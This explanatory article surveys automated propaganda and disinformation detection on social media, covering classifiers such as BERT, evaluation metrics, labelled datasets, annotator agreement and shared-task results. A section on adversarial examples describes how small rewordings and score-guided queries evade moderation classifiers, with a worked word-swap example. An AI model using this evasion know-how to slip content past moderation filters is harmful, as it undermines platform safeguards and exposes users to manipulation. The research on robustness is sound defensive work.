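# Automated detection of propaganda and disinformation in social-media posts, and how small text changes defeat it

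## What the classifiers look for and how they decide

Automated detection of propaganda and disinformation uses text classifiers, programs that sort texts into classes, to find posts meant to manipulate or mislead readers on Twitter (now X) and similar platforms. Developers collect posts that are already labelled, and a learning algorithm derives the sorting rules from them by adjusting the program until its output matches the labels as closely as possible. *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion, 2023) describes the use of such classifiers as common on large platforms, either to filter posts before a human moderator reviews them or as an automated detection system.

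Researchers measure how often these classifiers label posts correctly and how easily authors can evade them. People who post propaganda have a reason to try again after a removal, and a barely noticeable change to a word or character is sometimes enough to avoid detection.

### Propaganda, disinformation, rumour and credibility

Researchers still use a definition of propaganda published in 1938 by the Institute for Propaganda Analysis, an American group. It describes propaganda as expression "deliberately designed to influence opinions or actions of other individuals or groups" towards ends fixed in advance. In *A Survey on Computational Propaganda Detection*, Da San Martino, Cresci and colleagues (2020) stress two elements of this definition, the attempt to influence and the purpose behind it. Propaganda can rest on true or false claims, and its aims can be harmful, harmless or even good.

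Disinformation is false or misleading content spread with intent to deceive. Without that intent, it is misinformation, as when people share a false story with friends in good faith. The European Union's *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2025) makes nearly the same distinction, though it also counts content spread for economic or political gain as disinformation. It excludes satire, reporting errors and clearly identified partisan commentary.

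Propaganda and falsehood are separate properties, as two invented posts show. The press office of a governing party writes, "Crime fell 12 per cent this year. Every true son of Norland knows whom to thank, and only traitors want the old days back!" Even if the figure is correct, the post is propaganda because it uses patriotism and insult to win support for the party. A neighbour writes, "The pharmacy on Mill Street is open until ten tonight," when it closed at six. This post is false but not propaganda, and it is misinformation because the neighbour misremembered the closing time. If a rival shop had posted the same sentence to send customers on a wasted trip, it would be disinformation.

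A program that receives only the words cannot separate those last two cases. People struggle with them too. *Defining Disinformation across EU and VLOP Policies* (2024), a European Digital Media Observatory report on the rules of the EU and of very large online platforms (VLOPs), calls the distinction between intentional and inadvertent deception challenging and in many cases perhaps impossible. Da San Martino and colleagues argue that finding the intent behind a campaign requires looking beyond individual texts, including at the accounts that spread it. A single text can, however, show propaganda techniques, which are named rhetorical devices such as loaded language or flag-waving (an appeal to patriotism or group identity), so many datasets label these techniques.

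A rumour is a circulating claim that nobody has verified at the time of posting. *Detection and Resolution of Rumours in Social Media* (Zubiaga, Aker and colleagues, 2017) explains that it may turn out true, false or partly false, or stay unresolved. Some papers use "rumour detection" to mean separating rumours from other posts. Others, including the survey *Rumor Detection on Social Media* (2019), use it to mean judging whether a rumour is true, so two accuracy figures under that name may measure different things.

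Credibility is the loosest of these terms. Srba, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Automatic Credibility Assessment of Textual Credibility Signals*, find no single accepted definition. They tie it to believability, trust and reliability, and point out that content can lack credibility without being false. Experiments need something firmer. Przybyła and colleagues built a benchmark, BODEGA, in which "non-credible" means any of the following, depending on the task:

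- an article from a hyperpartisan outlet
- a sentence that contains a propaganda technique
- a claim that the supplied evidence refutes
- a thread that starts from a rumour

Of these, only the refuted claim has to be false.

### From a post to a decision

The Norland post can show how a classifier works, with BERT as the example. Google researchers introduced this language model and described how it works in a 2018 paper (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, *BERT*), and many detection studies still use it as a baseline.

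The software first splits the post into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of 30,000 entries. "Crime" probably has its own entry, but "Norland" probably does not, so it is split into pieces such as "Nor" and "land". This step matters for attacks because a misspelt "traitors" is also split into unfamiliar pieces, which changes the model's input even though a reader still recognizes the word.

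Each token then becomes a vector, a list of numbers, which has 768 entries in the smaller version of BERT. This vector is the sum of one vector for the token, one for its position and one for the sentence it belongs to. Each of the model's twelve layers then recalculates every vector using all the others, so "old" gets different numbers next to "days" than next to "man". A special marker in front of the text also has a vector, which represents the whole post after the last layer.

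A final layer turns this summary vector into one raw value per class. Say the values are 2.0 for propaganda and 0.5 for no propaganda. The softmax function converts them into scores that add up to 1:

score(propaganda) = e^2.0 / (e^2.0 + e^0.5) = 7.39 / 9.04 ≈ 0.82

In the last step, the classifier compares the score with a threshold, typically 0.5. Since 0.82 is higher, it labels the post "propaganda". With a threshold of 0.9, it would not. The score reflects how closely the post resembles the training examples with that label, and does not guarantee that 82 per cent of posts scoring 0.82 are propaganda.

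### Four kinds of model

The simplest classifiers count single words and short word sequences, called n-grams, and a method such as logistic regression learns a weight for each. For example, "traitors" might raise the score by a fixed amount wherever it appears in the post. These models need little computing power and are easy to inspect, but they ignore word order beyond the short sequences.

Recurrent networks process tokens one at a time and keep a running summary. A BiLSTM (bidirectional long short-term memory network) does this once forwards and once backwards. In the version that Przybyła and colleagues tested, each direction produces 128 numbers, and a final layer computes the two class scores from the combined 256. The model has about a million adjustable parameters. They trained it from scratch, so everything it encodes about English comes from the task's labelled examples.

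BERT and related transformer models have an advantage because they are pretrained on a large body of text before developers train them to detect propaganda. In pretraining, the training program picks 15 per cent of the tokens in the text, hides most of them, and adjusts the model until it predicts the originals from the words on both sides. BERT was pretrained on 3.3 billion words from books and Wikipedia. Developers then fine-tune the model by adding one output layer and continuing training on labelled posts. Devlin and colleagues could fine-tune BERT for each of their own tasks in at most an hour on a single specialised processor unit.

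RoBERTa keeps BERT's design but improves the pretraining, using 160 gigabytes of text that include news and web pages. BERTweet applies the same procedure to 850 million English tweets. Nguyen, Vu and Nguyen (2020) reasoned in *BERTweet* that models trained on books handle tweets poorly because tweets are short and full of abbreviations, typing errors and hashtags. Their software replaces every user name and link with a standard placeholder, after which the average tweet is about 25 tokens long. On irony detection, BERTweet scored 74.6 and a RoBERTa of the same design scored 71.0, despite BERTweet's using half as much pretraining text.

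Prompted models are large language models that receive an instruction and perhaps a few examples, with no further training. In *Unmasking Propaganda*, Creanga, Lihor and Dinu (2026) gave models from five companies a whole news article and told them to list which of 14 techniques it contained. In a variant, the models also had to explain each choice. The models answer in text, so there may be no score or threshold to adjust. Large language models can also be fine-tuned, as Przybyła and colleagues did with Gemma, a Google model with 2 or 7 billion parameters, using the same labels as for BERT.

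Classifiers that receive only the post are limited to responding to its wording. If training articles from unreliable outlets tend to use certain phrases, those phrases raise the score, whether or not the claims are true. A fine-tuned classifier would score the Norland post the same if crime had risen. Fact-checking systems address this by adding evidence to the input. One BODEGA example pairs the claim that David Bowie only sold records in Jamaica with a Wikipedia sentence about worldwide sales of about 140 million, and the classifier has to output whether the evidence supports or refutes the claim. The task supplies the evidence, although finding it is a hard part of fact-checking in practice. Prompted models are a partial exception to the wording limit because they retain many facts from training, and Srba and colleagues even list language models among the sources a fact-checking method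 can consult. Those retained facts are little help with a claim about this morning's news unless the model can also search.

### How researchers score a classifier

Nearly every figure in this field is calculated from a table of counts. The counts below are reconstructed from the average precision and recall of the BERTweet classifier in *HQP*. For that study, Maarouf, Bär and colleagues (2023) had people label 30,000 English posts about the Russo-Ukrainian war and tested fine-tuned models on a fifth of them.

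| | Classifier: propaganda | Classifier: not propaganda | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Label: propaganda** | 651 (true positives, TP) | 271 (false negatives, FN) | 922 |
| **Label: not propaganda** | 294 (false positives, FP) | 4,784 (true negatives, TN) | 5,078 |
| **Total** | 945 | 5,055 | 6,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged posts that deserve the flag, and recall is the share of propaganda posts that the classifier catches. F1 is their harmonic mean, which stays low if either of them is low:

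- Precision = TP / (TP + FP) = 651 / 945 ≈ 0.69
- Recall = TP / (TP + FN) = 651 / 922 ≈ 0.71
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) ≈ 0.70

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, would be 0.91 here. That is only 0.06 higher than the 0.85 a program would get on the same posts by never flagging anything.

F1 can also take the other class as its object. For "not propaganda" it comes to 0.94. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores of all classes:

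Macro-F1 = (F1 of class 1 + … + F1 of class K) / K = (0.70 + 0.94) / 2 ≈ 0.82

Weighted-F1 averages the classes' F1 scores, weighted by each class's share of posts, and gives 0.91. So the same 6,000 decisions yield 0.70, 0.82 or 0.91, depending on which F1 a paper reports, and papers sometimes mislabel the score. Creanga and colleagues report a macro-F1 of 63.62 (on a scale of 100) for Gemini Flash 2.5, their best prompted model, but that number is the harmonic mean of precision and recall pooled over all techniques. The average of the model's 14 technique scores is only about 52, because the model does very well on loaded language, which is common, and badly on bandwagon appeals.

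Their results also show that F1 alone can obscure differences in recall and precision. Gemini Flash 2.5 had a recall of 78 and a precision of 54, while a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 had a recall of 45 and a precision of 72. A moderator who wants to miss little would choose Gemini, but one who worries about removing legitimate posts might well prefer the older GPT-3.5, even though its F1 is eight points lower. Precision also depends on the base rate, which is the share of all posts in a stream that actually belong to the class sought.

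AUC (area under the curve) avoids the choice of a threshold. It is the chance that a random propaganda post gets a higher score than a random other post:

AUC = pairs in which the propaganda post scores higher / all pairs of one propaganda and one other post

AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen propaganda post above a randomly chosen non-propaganda post, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The BERTweet classifier in the table has an AUC of 0.92 and an F1 of 0.70. These figures are compatible because the classifier ranks posts well but misses three in ten propaganda posts at the threshold used.

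All of these measures treat the labels as the truth, so they are only as good as the people or rules behind the labels. Annotator agreement is the usual check. Cohen's kappa compares how often two people agree (p_o) with how often they would agree by chance (p_e), given how many posts each of them marks:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Suppose two annotators each mark 15 posts in 100 as propaganda and agree on 90 of the 100. They would be expected to agree on 74.5 by chance, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.745) / 0.255, or about 0.61. Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to disagreement. It equals 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement) and can handle more than two annotators.

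### Adversarial examples and what an attacker can see

An adversarial example is a text that someone has altered to change a classifier's decision, while its meaning, and so its correct label, stays the same. In tests by Przybyła and colleagues, a BiLSTM classified a sentence about "the hysteria of the left" as propaganda with 95 per cent certainty. An attack program tried 26 rewordings and found that replacing "Despite" with "Given" at the start changed the output to "no propaganda", with 55 per cent certainty. The swap slightly alters the sentence's logic, but leaves "hysteria" and the reason for the label in place. Whether a change preserves meaning is often a matter of judgement, so BODEGA also scores how similar the two texts are.

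Every submission of a text to the target classifier, the one under attack, is a query. Queries are the main cost of an attack, since a service can limit how many texts a user submits. How many an attacker needs depends largely on what comes back:

- **Full access (white-box).** The attacker has the model itself and can calculate which words move the score most.
- **Scores only.** The attacker sees that a rewording lowered the score from 0.95 to 0.80, keeps it, and goes on from there.
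- **Decisions only.** The attacker learns whether the text passed. A rewording that almost worked looks the same as one that did nothing.

Researchers usually call an attack black-box if the attacker has no access to the model's interior, whether or not the attack uses the model's scores. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) classes attacks on a finished model's input as "evasion" and also treats white-box and black-box evasion separately. BODEGA uses an intermediate setting that its creators call grey-box, in which the attacker gets scores, a general description of the model and the training data, but not the model's internal weights. Przybyła and colleagues argue that this is realistic because platforms rarely publish their models, while most developers build on the same few well-known designs. Access to scores is the less realistic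 part, because someone whose post disappears from a platform normally sees only the decision. Success rates from score-based experiments therefore probably overstate what the same method would achieve on a platform with the same number of queries.

### The kinds of evidence

The evidence on these classifiers comes from several kinds of study, and a good result in one does not carry over to the next. Annotation studies show whether people can agree on what propaganda is, which limits what any program can learn from their labels. Benchmark tests measure how well a classifier reproduces such labels on posts much like its training data, and transfer tests measure how well it handles posts on a new topic, from a new source or from a later year. Controlled attacks measure how often a change that keeps the meaning flips the decision, and how many queries the attack needs. Defence experiments measure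 how much a countermeasure reduces that weakness, at least against the attacks its designers tried. Only observation of live platforms can show whether real propagandists use such changes and whether the filters in service catch them, and this is the evidence outsiders have the least access to.

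## Datasets and labels: what annotators mark and how far they agree

A text classifier needs thousands of labelled posts, and reading them takes time. Propaganda is also rare (well below 0.1 per cent of social-media content, according to Maarouf and colleagues), so people who read random posts will find hardly any. Most large datasets therefore use weak labels, which a rule assigns without a person judging the post. The rule may be based on who published the text, who runs the account or what other users replied.

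### Labels from the source of a text

In *Truth of Varying Shades* (2017), Rashkin, Choi and colleagues sorted about 74,000 news articles into four classes: trusted, satire, hoax and propaganda. They gave every article the class of its outlet, and took the classes of the seven unreliable websites from a list in *US News & World Report*. All 33,449 propaganda articles came from two of these sites, so a classifier can identify them by learning the writing style of those two sites. The paper's classifier had an F1 of 0.91 on articles from outlets in the training data and 0.65 on articles from other outlets.

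A later collection, QProp, has 51,294 articles from 104 outlets, of which ten outlets are labelled as propagandistic. Having more outlets helps, but the 2020 survey by Da San Martino and colleagues reports that classifiers trained on outlet-level labels may still learn to recognize the source.

Labels based on the outlet are also wrong for some articles. Propagandistic outlets sometimes publish objective pieces to gain credibility, and respected outlets sometimes push an agenda, as Da San Martino, Yu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Propaganda in News Articles*. They consider such labels useful for training a detector but not for testing it fairly.

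Wang, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Cross-Domain Learning for Classifying Propaganda in Online Contents*, used the same approach on Twitter. Their dataset, TWE, contains 17,926 tweets. Half were posted in 2016 by accounts of the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that ran fake American profiles, and half are random tweets from June 2009. A classifier could separate the two halves by date alone, for example by detecting references to the 2016 election. When Wang and colleagues removed proper nouns, performance dropped across their datasets, which suggests that the models had partly learned topics.

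Twitter itself identified the Russian accounts, and in October 2018 it began to publish an archive of posts from accounts it tied to states. The first release contained more than 10 million tweets from accounts tied to Russia and Iran. Outsiders cannot check most of the evidence behind these attributions. The label applies to the whole account, so even a troll's remark about the weather counts as state propaganda. The archive has no ordinary posts for comparison, so anyone who trains a classifier on it must find some elsewhere and risks repeating TWE's problem with dates.

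### Labels from accusations

Vijayaraghavan and Vosoughi (2022) labeled the tweets in *TWEETSPIN* by searching other users' replies and quote tweets for the names of propaganda techniques and related phrases. For example, they labeled a tweet "whataboutism" if someone replied "Whataboutism again?" The dataset has about 210,000 English tweets. Three quarters carry one of 18 technique labels, and the rest count as non-propaganda.

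People often call something propaganda just to argue against it. They probably accuse opponents more readily than allies, and propaganda that convinces all its readers draws no accusation. Still, when the dataset's creators had three crowdworkers label 1,000 of the tweets, the majority choice matched the weak label in 89.3 per cent of cases. The workers also agreed closely with each other, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two people) of 0.85.

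### Fact-checks and rumour threads

Fact-checkers read the statements they judge, but they rate whether a statement is true, not whether it is propaganda. LIAR, a widely used dataset, contains about 12,800 short statements, mostly by American politicians, that the website PolitiFact rated on a six-level scale from "true" to "pants on fire". Most of the statements come from speeches, interviews and advertisements, so LIAR is of little use for studying the language of tweets.

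Labels based on PolitiFact's ratings also depend on where a developer divides true from false. Rashkin and colleagues examined 4,366 PolitiFact quotations and found that 56 per cent had one of the three middle ratings. To get two classes, they counted "half true" as true. Another team could count it as false and train a classifier on opposite labels for a fifth of the quotations. Selection is also a problem, because fact-checkers choose claims that already look doubtful or important, including those rated "true" in LIAR.

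Rumour datasets include the conversation around a post. For PHEME, journalists read Twitter threads about breaking news, such as the 2014 unrest in Ferguson and the 2015 attack on *Charlie Hebdo*. In the version with five events, they marked 1,972 of the 5,802 threads as rumours. Twitter15 and Twitter16 have 1,490 and 818 threads in four classes: true rumour, false rumour, unverified rumour and non-rumour. The verdicts come from debunking sites such as Snopes. In both cases, the label reflects what people knew when they assigned it.

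A single label can also hide what is wrong with a post. *A Second Pandemic?* (Nakov, Alam and colleagues, 2021) uses a small dataset of 504 English and 218 Arabic tweets about COVID-19, labelled with answers to seven questions. One question is whether the tweet makes a checkable claim, another is whether it probably contains false information, and others are about whether it could do harm. The answers therefore distinguish a true but dangerous post from a false but harmless one.

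### What "trustworthy" means

Developers also need examples of content that is not propaganda, and they often call this class "trusted" or "trustworthy". *Separating Facts from Fiction* (2017), for example, contrasts "suspicious" with "trusted" news posts on Twitter. However, many datasets include posts or articles in this class because nobody flagged them or their source, and nobody has verified them.

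In QProp, an article counts as trustworthy if Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates news media, does not consider its outlet propagandistic. Rashkin and colleagues took their trusted articles from Gigaword, a newswire archive that includes the Associated Press but also Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency. The ordinary tweets in TWE are a random sample, so some may well be propaganda.

A classifier trained on such data learns what unflagged text looks like. In the experiment by Rashkin and colleagues, the terms that counted most towards "trusted" included "washington" and "on monday", which are common in news agency reports. A "credible" label usually means only that the post bears little resemblance to the flagged examples.

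### HQP: 30,000 posts read by people

Maarouf and colleagues created HQP to replace weak labels with human judgement and to measure the difference. From tweets posted between February 2021 and October 2022, they collected 2.5 million that other users had apparently accused of spreading Russian propaganda or lies, and 2.5 million others about the war in Ukraine. Removing duplicates, very short posts and posts not in English left about 3.2 million. They drew 30,000 of these for annotation, favouring posts with phrases typical of propaganda, such as "nobody talks about".

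The annotators were crowdworkers from the UK and the US, all native speakers of English enrolled at a university. Two of them labelled each post. The researchers had revised the instructions three times, until Krippendorff's alpha in trial rounds passed 0.8. The researchers also labelled ten posts in every batch of 100. If a worker got more than two of these wrong, or if the kappa between the two workers was 0.4 or lower, the researchers discarded the batch and had it labelled again. This happened with 7.5 per cent of the batches. When two workers disagreed about a post, one of the 25 best annotators decided the label.

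Of the posts, 4,610 (15 per cent) were labelled as propaganda. Agreement (Cohen's kappa) was 0.71 on whether a post was propaganda and 0.62 on its stance, such as against Ukraine or for the Russian government. These figures probably overstate how far people agree without supervision, because the researchers had removed the batches with the most disagreement. Workers disagreed, for instance, on "Putin Says Russia 'Has Not Lost Anything'", which could be a neutral headline or a way of spreading the claim.

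#### Weak labels against human labels

The researchers then gave the same 30,000 posts a weak label, based on whether other users had accused them. This label matched the human label for only 41 per cent of posts, whereas never flagging anything would have matched it for 85 per cent. Most of the errors were false alarms, because the annotators judged only 15 per cent of the posts to be propaganda. At least 43 per cent of the dataset must therefore be posts that users had accused and annotators cleared.

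This is far from the 89.3 per cent that Vijayaraghavan and Vosoughi reported, but the two teams tested different rules. TWEETSPIN's search terms were tied to particular techniques. In HQP, a reply matched if it contained the words "war" and "lies", as many ordinary replies do. HQP's annotators also had a narrower task because they looked only for pro-Russian propaganda.

To see how labels affect a classifier, Maarouf and colleagues fine-tuned three language models on four sets of labels and tested them all on posts with human labels from HQP. The results for BERTweet, averaged over five runs and on a scale of 0 to 100, were:

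| Training labels | Precision | Recall | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| TWE (source of the tweet) | 14.75 | 53.47 | 47.22 |
| TWEETSPIN method, rebuilt with 3.2 million posts | 23.33 | 59.25 | 63.85 |
| HQP posts, weak labels | 16.16 | 68.22 | 56.64 |
| HQP posts, human labels | 68.86 | 70.65 | 92.25 |

The best AUC with weak labels was 64.03, from BERT with the TWEETSPIN method. The TWE labels were no better than guessing. The last two rows are the cleanest comparison because they use the same posts and only the labels differ. Recall hardly changes, but precision rises from 16% with weak labels to 69%. At 16% precision, about five in six flagged posts were harmless, roughly the share that random flagging would produce.

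Some of this gap comes from the test itself, because annotators followed the same instructions when labeling the training and test data. A classifier trained on accusations learns to detect what Twitter users denounce, which overlaps only partly with what Maarouf and colleagues asked their annotators to find. The experiment therefore measures a difference in definition as well as error. Even so, weak labels do not give developers a classifier that follows HQP's definition.

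Human labels are expensive, so the team also tried using fewer of them. They turned the task into filling a gap in a sentence, as in pretraining, and fine-tuned the model on a small sample. With 512 labelled posts for training and validation, the AUC was 80.27, but the F1 was only 44, compared with 70 for the full dataset. The sample also had to contain 256 propaganda posts. In HQP, where 15 per cent of posts are propaganda, someone would have to read about 1,700 posts to find that many, and far more in an ordinary stream.

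#### Propaganda for one side only

One of HQP's published examples is labelled "not propaganda", though it closely fits the 1938 definition of propaganda quoted in the annotators' instructions. The post begins "STOP RUSSIAN AGGRESSION AGAINST #UKRAINE", calls for closing the sky over Ukraine and excluding Russia from the Security Council, and ends with hashtags against Putin.

The label follows from another rule in the same instructions, which required annotators to count misinformation and slogans in favour of the Russian government as propaganda and to ignore propaganda that did not favour it. The stated reason is that "we are only interested in detecting Russian propaganda". Maarouf and colleagues say they chose this war for its importance to global politics and the size of the Russian campaign. They also argue that propaganda is complex and subjective, so annotators need precise rules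 for each context. The rule probably makes agreement easier, because deciding which side a post favours is simpler than judging whether its author meant to manipulate anyone.

A classifier trained on HQP detects pro-Russian messages about the war in Ukraine, so a platform that used it as a general propaganda filter would remove pro-Russian slogans and leave pro-Ukrainian ones. It may also flag people who are simply stating an opinion. The HQP paper lists as difficult a post whose writer denies supporting Russia but claims that Ukraine has a "staggering" number of Nazis. The post is labeled "propaganda", although the text alone does not reveal the writer's intent.

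### From 18 techniques to 23

Technique labels avoid part of this problem because they describe how a text persuades, whichever side it supports. Da San Martino and colleagues introduced the set of 18 that most later work builds on. They chose techniques that a reader can recognize without outside information. This excluded card stacking, the selective use of facts, which only someone who knows the omitted facts can spot. Six of the labels, with examples from their paper, are:

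- **Loaded language** uses emotional words: "a lone lawmaker's childish shouting".
- **Name calling** attaches a label to a person or group: "Bush the Lesser".
- **Doubt** questions someone's credibility: "Is he ready to be the Mayor?"
- **Black-and-white fallacy** presents too few options: "There is no alternative to war".
- **Whataboutism** answers criticism with a charge of hypocrisy, as when Russian state television replied to American criticism by pointing to the treatment of Black Americans.
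- **Reductio ad Hitlerum** rejects an idea by linking it to a hated group: "Only one kind of person can think this way: a communist."

Six professional annotators marked these techniques in 451 news articles and found 7,485 instances. Loaded language made up a third of them, while straw man, the distortion of an opponent's argument, appeared only 15 times, too few for most classifiers to learn the label. Da San Martino, Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues (2020) therefore reduced the set to 14 for a competition the next year, *SemEval-2020 Task 11*. They merged straw man and red herring with whataboutism, and bandwagon with reductio ad Hitlerum, and dropped deliberate vagueness. This made the data easier to learn from without simplifying the annotators' task, since they had still worked with all 18 labels.

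*Detecting Propaganda Techniques in Memes* (2021) uses 22 labels. The additions include smears, which became the most common label for whole memes, and glittering generalities, which are appeals to values such as freedom. A 2023 competition on news in several languages used 23 labels and renamed some, such as whataboutism, which became "appeal to hypocrisy". *ProBel* (2026) also uses 23 labels but groups them into six broader categories because many are too rare for reliable training. *Overview of the WANLP 2022 Shared Task* (2022) describes a competition that extended technique labels to Arabic tweets. Because the label sets differ, a score on 14 merged labels is not directly comparable with a score on 23.

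### How far annotators agree on techniques

HQP's annotators mostly agreed on whether a post was propaganda. In *Hybrid Annotation for Propaganda Detection* (Sahitaj, Sahitaj and colleagues, 2025), three annotators each chose the most important of 14 techniques for each of 355 posts that already had HQP's propaganda label. All three chose the same technique for only 7.6 per cent of posts.

The table compares this result with those of other studies. Gamma measures how far annotators agree on both the position and the label of marked passages, and it tends to give lower values than alpha.

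| Study | Texts | Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| *When Agents Persuade* (2026) | News-style articles | Two people, propaganda or not | kappa 0.81 |
| Maarouf and colleagues | Tweets | Two people, propaganda or not | kappa 0.71 |
| Da San Martino and colleagues | News articles | Two people, passages and techniques | gamma 0.24 and 0.28 |
| Da San Martino and colleagues | News articles | Each person and the final labels | gamma 0.39 to 0.74 |
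| *Detecting Propaganda Techniques in Memes* | Memes | Each person and the final labels | alpha 0.56 to 0.91 |
| *Detecting Propaganda Techniques in Code-Switched Social Media Text* (2023) | Posts that mix two languages | Two people, several techniques allowed | alpha 0.76 |
| Vijayaraghavan and Vosoughi | Tweets | Three people, one of 19 labels | Fleiss' kappa 0.85 |
| Sahitaj and colleagues | Tweets | Three people, one of 14 techniques | alpha 0.12 |

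Some of the agreement values are high because of how the researchers calculated them. In the news and meme studies, annotators discussed their choices before settling on the final labels, so comparing an annotator with those labels partly compares them with their own decision. When annotators labelled news articles independently, agreement was much lower, at 0.24 and 0.28 for the two teams.

Most disagreements between the news annotators arose because one had marked a passage and the other had not. They rarely disagreed over which technique a passage contained. After discussion, they kept 53 per cent of the instances that only one of them had marked, which suggests that missing an instance and marking one wrongly were about equally common.

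Annotators in the tweet study by Sahitaj and colleagues had to choose one technique per post, which caused much of their disagreement. Many posts use several techniques, so annotators who noticed the same ones could still disagree about which mattered most. In the code-switched posts, annotators could mark several techniques, and alpha was 0.76. The high agreement on TWEETSPIN is harder to explain. Its creators had searched for phrases associated with each technique, such as "experts say" for appeal to authority, and these phrases may have made the right label obvious.

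Agreement also varies by technique. *When Agents Persuade* covers detectors for six techniques but excludes "doubt" from the reliable ones because annotators agreed too little on it. An honest question about a candidate's experience can have the same wording as an attempt to undermine that candidate.

Annotators' own politics may also affect their labels. Before hiring professionals, Da San Martino and colleagues tried crowdworkers and found that the average worker was unlikely to recognize obvious propaganda that matched the worker's own beliefs. Two annotators with the same views can therefore agree perfectly while both miss the same propaganda. HQP used crowdworkers from two Western countries, and any bias they shared would not show up in its kappa.

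### Letting a language model label first

Sahitaj and colleagues then tested whether a language model could make annotators more consistent. They gave Llama 3.3, an open 70-billion-parameter model from late 2024, a definition and an example of each technique. The model marked suspicious passages in HQP's propaganda posts, explained its choices, and labelled each passage and then the whole post. Three annotators saw the passages and their labels, but not the explanations or the label for the whole post. The annotators could not edit the passages, and again chose one technique for each post.

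Agreement on the techniques, measured by alpha, rose from 0.12 to 0.59. All three annotators chose the same technique for 48 per cent of posts, up from 8 per cent, and the average time per post fell from 152 to 41 seconds. They also chose among three broad categories, such as emotional appeals, and alpha for these rose from 0.21 to 0.61.

The two rounds differed in more than the model's suggestions. The first used a random sample, while for the second the researchers selected posts so that the model's labels were more evenly represented. They also replaced the most experienced annotator with a new one. The researchers acknowledge that part of the time saved may be because the two remaining annotators had practised on the first round.

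A larger doubt is whether the annotators became more accurate or just followed the same suggestions. Their majority choice agreed with the model's hidden label for the whole post with a kappa of 0.84. That label was fairly easy to guess, because in posts with at least three marked passages it matched the first passage's label 77 per cent of the time. If all three annotators tended to adopt the suggestions, alpha would rise even where the model was wrong. A stronger test would include deliberately wrong suggestions and count how often the annotators rejected them.

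The model helped to find doubtful labels in HQP. It found no propagandistic passage in 94 of the 4,534 posts labelled as propaganda. The researchers read these 94 posts and judged that 30 contained fairly clear propaganda that the model had missed. Most of the others were news reports, discussions or opinion pieces without explicit propaganda, so HQP's annotators had probably been too quick to label them as propaganda.

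### The end of free Twitter data

Nearly all the tweet datasets here were collected when researchers could download posts in bulk for free. Twitter ended free access to its data interface in 2023, including its programme for academics. That year, a plan for a million posts a month cost $5,000. At that rate, the five million candidate posts for HQP would have cost about $25,000, not counting the replies that the researchers searched for accusations. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X 120 million euros, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

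Older datasets are also hard to reuse, because Twitter's rules led many researchers to share only tweet IDs. Vijayaraghavan and Vosoughi said they would release TWEETSPIN this way, with code for downloading the texts. Anyone who uses such a list now has to pay for the posts and cannot recover those that users or the platform have deleted. The platform suspends propaganda accounts more often than ordinary ones, so the surviving posts are probably a biased sample. Maarouf and colleagues described TWEETSPIN as not public and had to rebuild it with their own search, so their experiment tests TWEETSPIN's method, not its original labels.

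The restrictions also make it harder to keep datasets up to date. Maarouf and colleagues recommend collecting new posts and retraining regularly because propaganda narratives change. Their method for small samples reduces the cost of labelling, and pre-labelling by a language model might reduce it further, but researchers still have to obtain the posts.

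## Benchmark tests: the accuracy reported

In a benchmark test, researchers split a labelled dataset, train a classifier on one part, run it on the other and compare its output with the labels there. Both parts usually share the same sources, period and annotation rules, so the scores measure how well the classifier works under favourable conditions. Many benchmark scores come from shared tasks, which are competitions where every team gets the same training data and the organisers keep the test labels secret.

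### From credible topics to propaganda techniques

*Information Credibility on Twitter* (2011), by Castillo, Mendoza and Poblete, describes one of the first such tests on Twitter. The researchers used a classifier to sort groups of tweets about trending topics into credible and not credible, with people's judgements as the labels. The classifier used the tweets' wording, authors and links, and the way users reposted them. Its precision and recall were between 70 and 80 per cent.

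Later competitions concentrated on the text and on propaganda techniques. *Findings of the NLP4IF-2019 Shared Task on Fine-Grained Propaganda Detection* (Da San Martino, Barrón-Cedeño and Nakov, 2019) describes the first, which used news articles. SemEval, an annual series of language-processing competitions, used news articles again in 2020 and memes from public Facebook groups in 2021 (*SemEval-2021 Task 6*). *ArAIEval Shared Task* (Hasanain, Alam and colleagues, 2023) describes an Arabic competition that combined tweets with paragraphs from news articles and added a separate task on disinformation.

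The table gives the winning scores on a scale of 0 to 1. Micro-F1 pools the decisions on all classes before calculating precision and recall, so common classes count most. Micro-F1 equals accuracy if every text has exactly one label. Overlap F1 gives partial credit for a detected passage that partly matches the annotators' passage.

| Competition | Texts | Social-media posts? | Task | Classes | Best score | Measure |
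|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLP4IF-2019 | News | No | Does the sentence contain propaganda? | 2 | 0.63 | F1 for propaganda |
| NLP4IF-2019 | News | No | Find passages and name their techniques | 18 | 0.25 | Overlap F1 |
| SemEval-2020 Task 11 | News | No | Find passages | 2 | 0.52 | Overlap F1 |
| SemEval-2020 Task 11 | News | No | Name the technique in a given passage | 14 | 0.62 | Micro-F1 |
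| SemEval-2021 Task 6 | Memes, text only | Yes | Name the techniques | 20 | 0.59 | Micro-F1 |
| SemEval-2021 Task 6 | Memes, text only | Yes | Find passages and name their techniques | 20 | 0.48 | Overlap F1 |
| SemEval-2021 Task 6 | Memes, text and image | Yes | Name the techniques | 22 | 0.58 | Micro-F1 |
| ArAIEval 2023 | Arabic tweets and news | Partly | Does the text contain any technique? | 2 | 0.76 | Micro-F1 |
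| ArAIEval 2023 | Arabic tweets and news | Partly | Name the techniques | 23 | 0.57 | Micro-F1 |
| ArAIEval 2023 | Arabic tweets | Yes | Is the tweet disinformation? | 2 | 0.90 | Micro-F1 |
| ArAIEval 2023 | Arabic tweets | Yes | Name the kind of disinformation | 4 | 0.84 | Micro-F1 |

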